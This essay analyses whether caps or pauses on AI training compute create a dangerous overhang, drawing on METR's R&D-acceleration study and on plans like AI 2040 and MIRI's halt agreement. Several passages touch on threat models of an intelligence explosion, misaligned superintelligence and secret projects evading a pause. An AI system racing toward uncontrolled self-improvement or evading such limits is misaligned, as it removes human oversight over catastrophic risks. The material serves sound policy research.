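A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post suggested that a cap on compute could improve research. Labs that expect ever more compute look for ways to use it and neglect efficiency gains that are harder to find. With a fixed budget, they might discover fundamentally better methods, some of which would also work at larger scale. Once the cap ended, a given amount of compute would then produce a stronger model than it would have without the pause. In an extreme case, labs would overshoot the old trend and c would exceed 1.

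Stein-Perlman doubted that a pause in scaling would speed up algorithmic progress. He thought it would do so only if labs moved staff from scaling to algorithms, moved money (which he did not think was in short supply), or had left easy progress undone before the pause. He also noted that some improvements become possible or worthwhile only at larger scale. A commenter replied that researchers preparing for twice as much compute look for different improvements from researchers who expect no increase. One of his examples was RWKV, an alternative to the Transformer that he thought labs had largely ignored.

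Later studies of how much compute innovations require bear on this dispute. Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, and estimated how much compute the original experiments used. About half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, the compute used in such experiments is growing 2.5-fold a year, and if this trend continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. His figures may understate the compute needed, because they leave out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale. They may also overstate it, because researchers short of compute might run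 smaller experiments.

Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. They weight innovations by the compute each one saves, whereas Peter Barnett counts them equally. The Transformer fits both results. Its original experiments used only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight chips, so almost any cap would have allowed them, but most of its benefit appeared at far larger scales. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, researchers could still invent something similar, but they might overlook it because its advantage would look modest in small tests. If they did recognise it, labs would get the full benefit only after the cap ended, and the jump would be larger than the growth in compute alone implies.

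China looks like a natural test of the efficiency objection, because its companies have much less compute than American ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. China's DeepSeek-V3 was among the strongest open models when it came out. Peter Barnett catalogued 17 innovations for it, five of which DeepSeek had developed itself, although companies tend to cite their own work.

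But Chinese labs can learn from competitors who face no such shortage. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude to use as training data. The shortage is also less severe than official supply figures indicate. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Under a worldwide cap, no lab would have a stronger model to copy. China's record therefore shows that labs can follow a moving frontier with less compute, but it is weak evidence about how fast the frontier would move if every lab faced a cap.

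### AI that does AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures how much AI tools speed up research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

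The size of the effect is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

Under a compute cap, labs could keep using their existing models for research, so algorithms would improve faster than they did in 2023 and the cap would delay AI less. But labs would not get the larger models that would have sped up research further. Suppose today's models double the pace of research and next year's would quadruple it. Without a cap, the next two years would bring six years of progress at the old pace. If a cap kept labs at today's level of help, those two years would bring four. The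 actual loss would be smaller because better algorithms would improve the models even at fixed compute. When the cap ended, labs would have weaker research tools than they would have had without it, which lowers c.

Much depends on whether a cap also limits the compute that labs use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

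labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

where labour includes work done by AI. If AI multiplies labour by ten and research compute stays fixed, progress speeds up only 3.5-fold, because researchers cannot test all their new ideas. If compute also grows tenfold, progress speeds up tenfold. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive. Once he counts this expansion separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

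On this model, a cap on the size of single training runs would leave much of the acceleration in place, because labs could keep adding chips for smaller experiments. Tadepalli favours regulation that restricts research compute. Such a limit would slow algorithmic progress during the pause and leave labs with fewer untested methods to scale up when it ended, but they could still use any new data centres built by then to increase training compute suddenly.

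## Would a limit end suddenly, and how bad would a late jump be?

Overhang does no harm while a cap holds, so a late jump can happen only if the cap ends suddenly or somebody gets around it. In his AI Impacts post, Stein-Perlman called a sudden end to a cap on training compute "plausible but far from inevitable".

He listed several ways a limit could end. The policy might expire on a fixed date without renewal, or end when a condition written into it is met. The government might repeal it because opinions about AI had changed, or because of a "Sputnik moment", a foreign breakthrough as alarming as the Soviet satellite launched in 1957. A court might also find it illegal. If labs know the expiry date years ahead, they can have data centres ready for that day, but they would probably be less prepared for a court ruling.

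Whether companies can evade a limit depends on what it covers and how well governments can detect large training runs. Monitoring every run above 10²⁶ FLOP is much easier than monitoring every run above 10²⁰, but any fixed threshold gets harder to police as the world's stock of chips grows. Companies might also move abroad. Stein-Perlman did not know whether the United States could stop that, or whether it could restrict foreign companies' training runs. Even if American labs could not leave, he thought very strict rules that did not apply worldwide might soon make those labs irrelevant.

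In a personal 2026 essay, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, estimated how long a project evading a pause would need to catch up with a leader that had paused. If better algorithms halve the compute required every eight months, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute would take a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Research would probably slow during a pause, which would lengthen these times, but AI that does research could shorten them. Evasion on this scale would not cause an instant burst of progress by itself, but it could lead to one if other countries discovered the project and abandoned the limit.

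Whether countries cheat depends partly on how dangerous they believe superintelligence is. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if your country races to superintelligence and wins, 60 per cent if your rival does, and 10 per cent if both hold back. Racing against a rival that holds back therefore adds 40 percentage points to the risk. That gives a government that accepts these numbers a reason to hold back too, which a government that doubts the danger doesn't have.

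### Do bans last?

Heninger argued that limits don't usually end suddenly and completely. Governments find rules easier to enact than to repeal, and the people who won a temporary ban are still around when it comes up for renewal. The industry that opposes it has probably lost money and influence by then. When a ban ends, some restrictions tend to remain.

His example is recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different sources. In 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked researchers to suspend certain experiments. In 1975 a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the moratorium with guidelines that still prohibited some experiments and set conditions for others. The rules have since loosened but remain stricter than before the moratorium. However, scientists requested this moratorium themselves, and no large industry yet depended on the work.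 AI companies under a compute cap could keep selling their existing models, so they would still have plenty of money for lobbying.

Heninger also considered Prohibition, which the United States introduced in 1920 and completely reversed in 1933. He found no good data on the cost of producing alcohol, but people drank less after Prohibition than before it, so a ban can end this way without an obvious rebound.

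Governments have loosened AI rules within a few years of adopting them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office. In the European Union, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

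Neither rule capped compute. The American order used a compute threshold but let labs train above it, so revoking it did not unblock any training. The European duties concern things like documentation and human oversight, and they had not yet begun to apply. Both cases still weaken Heninger's generalisation, because they show that a change of president can end an AI policy overnight and that lawmakers will delay AI rules they have already passed. A cap that Congress wrote into law would be harder to undo than an executive order.

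A worldwide cap would be an agreement between rivals, so arms control is a closer comparison. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about a proposed US–China agreement on AI, gives two examples. The START and New START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades, but New START broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

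Stein-Perlman advised anyone designing a ceiling to decide in advance when it will end and what will follow. He preferred a permanent system in which auditors test large training runs for safety, or a ceiling that rises gradually. At the current growth rate of about fivefold a year, a three-year ceiling would leave labs about 125-fold behind the old trend. If the ceiling then rose tenfold a year, labs would take about seven years to catch up, progressing faster than usual but without a sudden 125-fold jump.

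### How much late time a pause costs

If the limit ends suddenly, the harm depends on how useful the lost time would have been. Stein-Perlman most valued the time shortly before AI becomes dangerous, partly because researchers would by then have a clearer idea of what dangerous models look like. Steady progress would also give standard-setters and auditors time to prepare. He thought society mostly needs AI to be widely used in order to adapt to it, whereas safety researchers only need labs to share their models with them.

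*Against "argument from overhang risk"* disputes that people who value late time should therefore oppose a pause. A pause reduces late time only if labs then use up the overhang faster than they would have made the same progress without a pause. People who think most safety work will happen near the end often expect that period to last only a couple of years. A pause would shorten it substantially only if labs used up the overhang within months, or a year at most, and the essay's author doubted they could.

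The argument against pausing also assumes that dangerous abilities appear only at the highest capability levels, and that lessons from safe models apply to dangerous ones. If those lessons don't apply, time late in AI development is worth much less.

The reply is convincing where labs still have to build the data centres they need. It is weaker if construction continues throughout the pause, because an enormous stock of chips might then be ready when the pause ends.

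It also matters when researchers get the extra time. Suppose that dangerous AI is three years away, that the last two years count as late time, and that progress after a pause runs at six times its normal speed. If a three-year pause begins now, labs reach dangerous AI six months after it ends. Researchers gain three years of earlier time but get only four months of late time instead of 24.

If the same pause begins two years later, when dangerous AI is one year away, researchers have already had 12 months of late time. They get another 36 during the pause and two more during the rapid progress afterward, for a total of 50 months. The pause still creates overhang, but it more than doubles the late time. An objection to pausing in 2023 that relied on the value of late time may therefore not apply in 2026, when models already do a substantial share of AI research.

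The 36 months would not all be equally useful, because researchers would be studying the same generation of models throughout. People also can't be sure that the end is near. If a pause comes too early and people conclude that it was pointless, they may refuse another when they need it.

### Bostrom's short, late pause

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) models these diminishing returns. Bostrom assumes that safety work progresses at a moderate rate before AGI exists. Once researchers have the system, they make very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fairly rapid progress for about another year. Progress then returns to its earlier rate for several years before becoming very slow. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it at full scale.

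He lists overhang among the ways a pause can backfire. In an extreme case, hardware and algorithms improve during the pause until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware and nobody can control who builds it. The pause he prefers would avoid much of this because it would be short, and it need not restrict chips or research.

How a limit ends depends on who imposes it. A leading company that pauses alone can wait only until a competitor catches up, and Bostrom estimated that any current lead is a few months. A government moratorium could last longer but might continue after it had served its purpose, and he thought a strict worldwide ban was even more likely to become permanent. He also suggested that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle.

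In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom prefers short delays partly because he considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average and might live for 1,400 years with superintelligence. If the only alternative were never to build it, launching immediately would increase their life expectancy even if the risk of annihilation were just below 97 per cent. When he posted the paper on LessWrong, he acknowledged that it sets aside the effects on future generations.

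Carlsmith thinks ignoring future people when deciding whether to delay AI would be a glaring moral omission. He also thinks Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5 per cent is too high, since about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75 per cent, die each year. By his figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects at least the first few years of delay to do this.

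Another critic replied that a pause followed by an overhang is a failed pause, because a successful one would stop progress in compute and algorithms too. But such a pause is a much broader policy than a compute cap and needs far more enforcement.

### Safety standards for each stage

Carlsmith warns against imagining a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. He prefers standards that apply at every new level of capability. Developers would move to the next level once they could show that doing so was safe enough. This kind of limit has no single end date on which labs could release everything they have saved up.

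He thinks compute is the easiest thing to restrict, because only a few companies make advanced chips and the equipment to produce them. Secret research is much harder to detect, and the surveillance needed to rule it out worldwide would be frightening. He therefore suggests tightening the compute limits as algorithms improve, and thinks this could work for at least a few years. Approving the next step is harder between rival countries than within one country. An international inspector would need to see a lab's most valuable secrets, and the United States would expect China to obtain them.

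Two proposals for the United States alone also tie the limit to the stage AI has reached. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggests thresholds for automated AI research. If labs cross a threshold that signals severe risk, they would have incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as running existing models and developing applications. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* begins with a simpler option, a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use internally. One way to enforce the pause would be to require companies to use all their computing power to run models. This would also stop large research experiments, but companies could keep buying chips and use them for training when the pause ended.

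### A delay until 2040

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, published a more ambitious plan, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, told Axios' *First look* that under the plan the final stage of development would take many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one year.

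The two governments would track chips, move them to data centres that both sides could inspect, and raise a shared ceiling on capabilities together. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed to the plan, the governments could locate about 98.5 per cent of existing chips. In the mid-2030s they would pause at AI roughly as capable as the best human experts and use it for safety research. Once they were confident that AI was aligned, around 2040 in the scenario, they would give it control over matters such as nuclear weapons. They could then resume developing superintelligence, or wait longer if the AI advised it.

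Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the plan would create a dangerous overhang by restricting the use of new algorithms while letting the stock of chips keep growing. Total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Companies would also have to publish new algorithms, including those they were barred from using, so a country that broke the agreement could adopt them all at once.

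The trade could still be worthwhile in terms of late time, since the world might lose a year but would already have gained several years of work with very capable AI. Forethought's stronger point is that overhang can make the limit less stable. If a secret project could reach superintelligence within a week, each country would be tempted to move first. Fear of a burst could therefore break an agreement, whereas Matthew Barnett expected that fear to keep a pause in place.

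The AI Futures Project proposes to deter cheating by having each country put nearly all its data centres where the other could destroy them if it cheated. Forethought doubts that either would carry out the threat, because the victim of cheating would lose its own data centres in return. Nvidia has already persuaded the US government to lift export controls on its chips, and the pressure not to destroy much of the economy would be far greater.

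Forethought instead leans towards first stopping the construction of chips and chip factories while software advances slowly. This would leave less overhang, and governments could add chips later if they needed them, which would be much easier than destroying chips they already had. The drawbacks are that software leaks easily and that large models whose written reasoning people can follow may be safer than smaller models whose reasoning nobody can read.

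Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no procedures for making decisions. That matters for overhang because raising the ceiling gradually depends on both governments agreeing when to do it.

### A halt without a timetable

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, drafted a stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit training compute, track AI chips and check their use. The coalition would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Existing AI applications would remain available. The halt would last until development could resume without the dangers that led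 to it.

The agreement would restrict research as well as training, so labs would have fewer new methods to exploit if it collapsed. The researchers, who published it in November 2025, thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that further advances in AI would make it less effective. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, a developer in November 2026 would need only about a third as much compute to reach the same capability, so an unchanged threshold would by then permit considerably stronger models.
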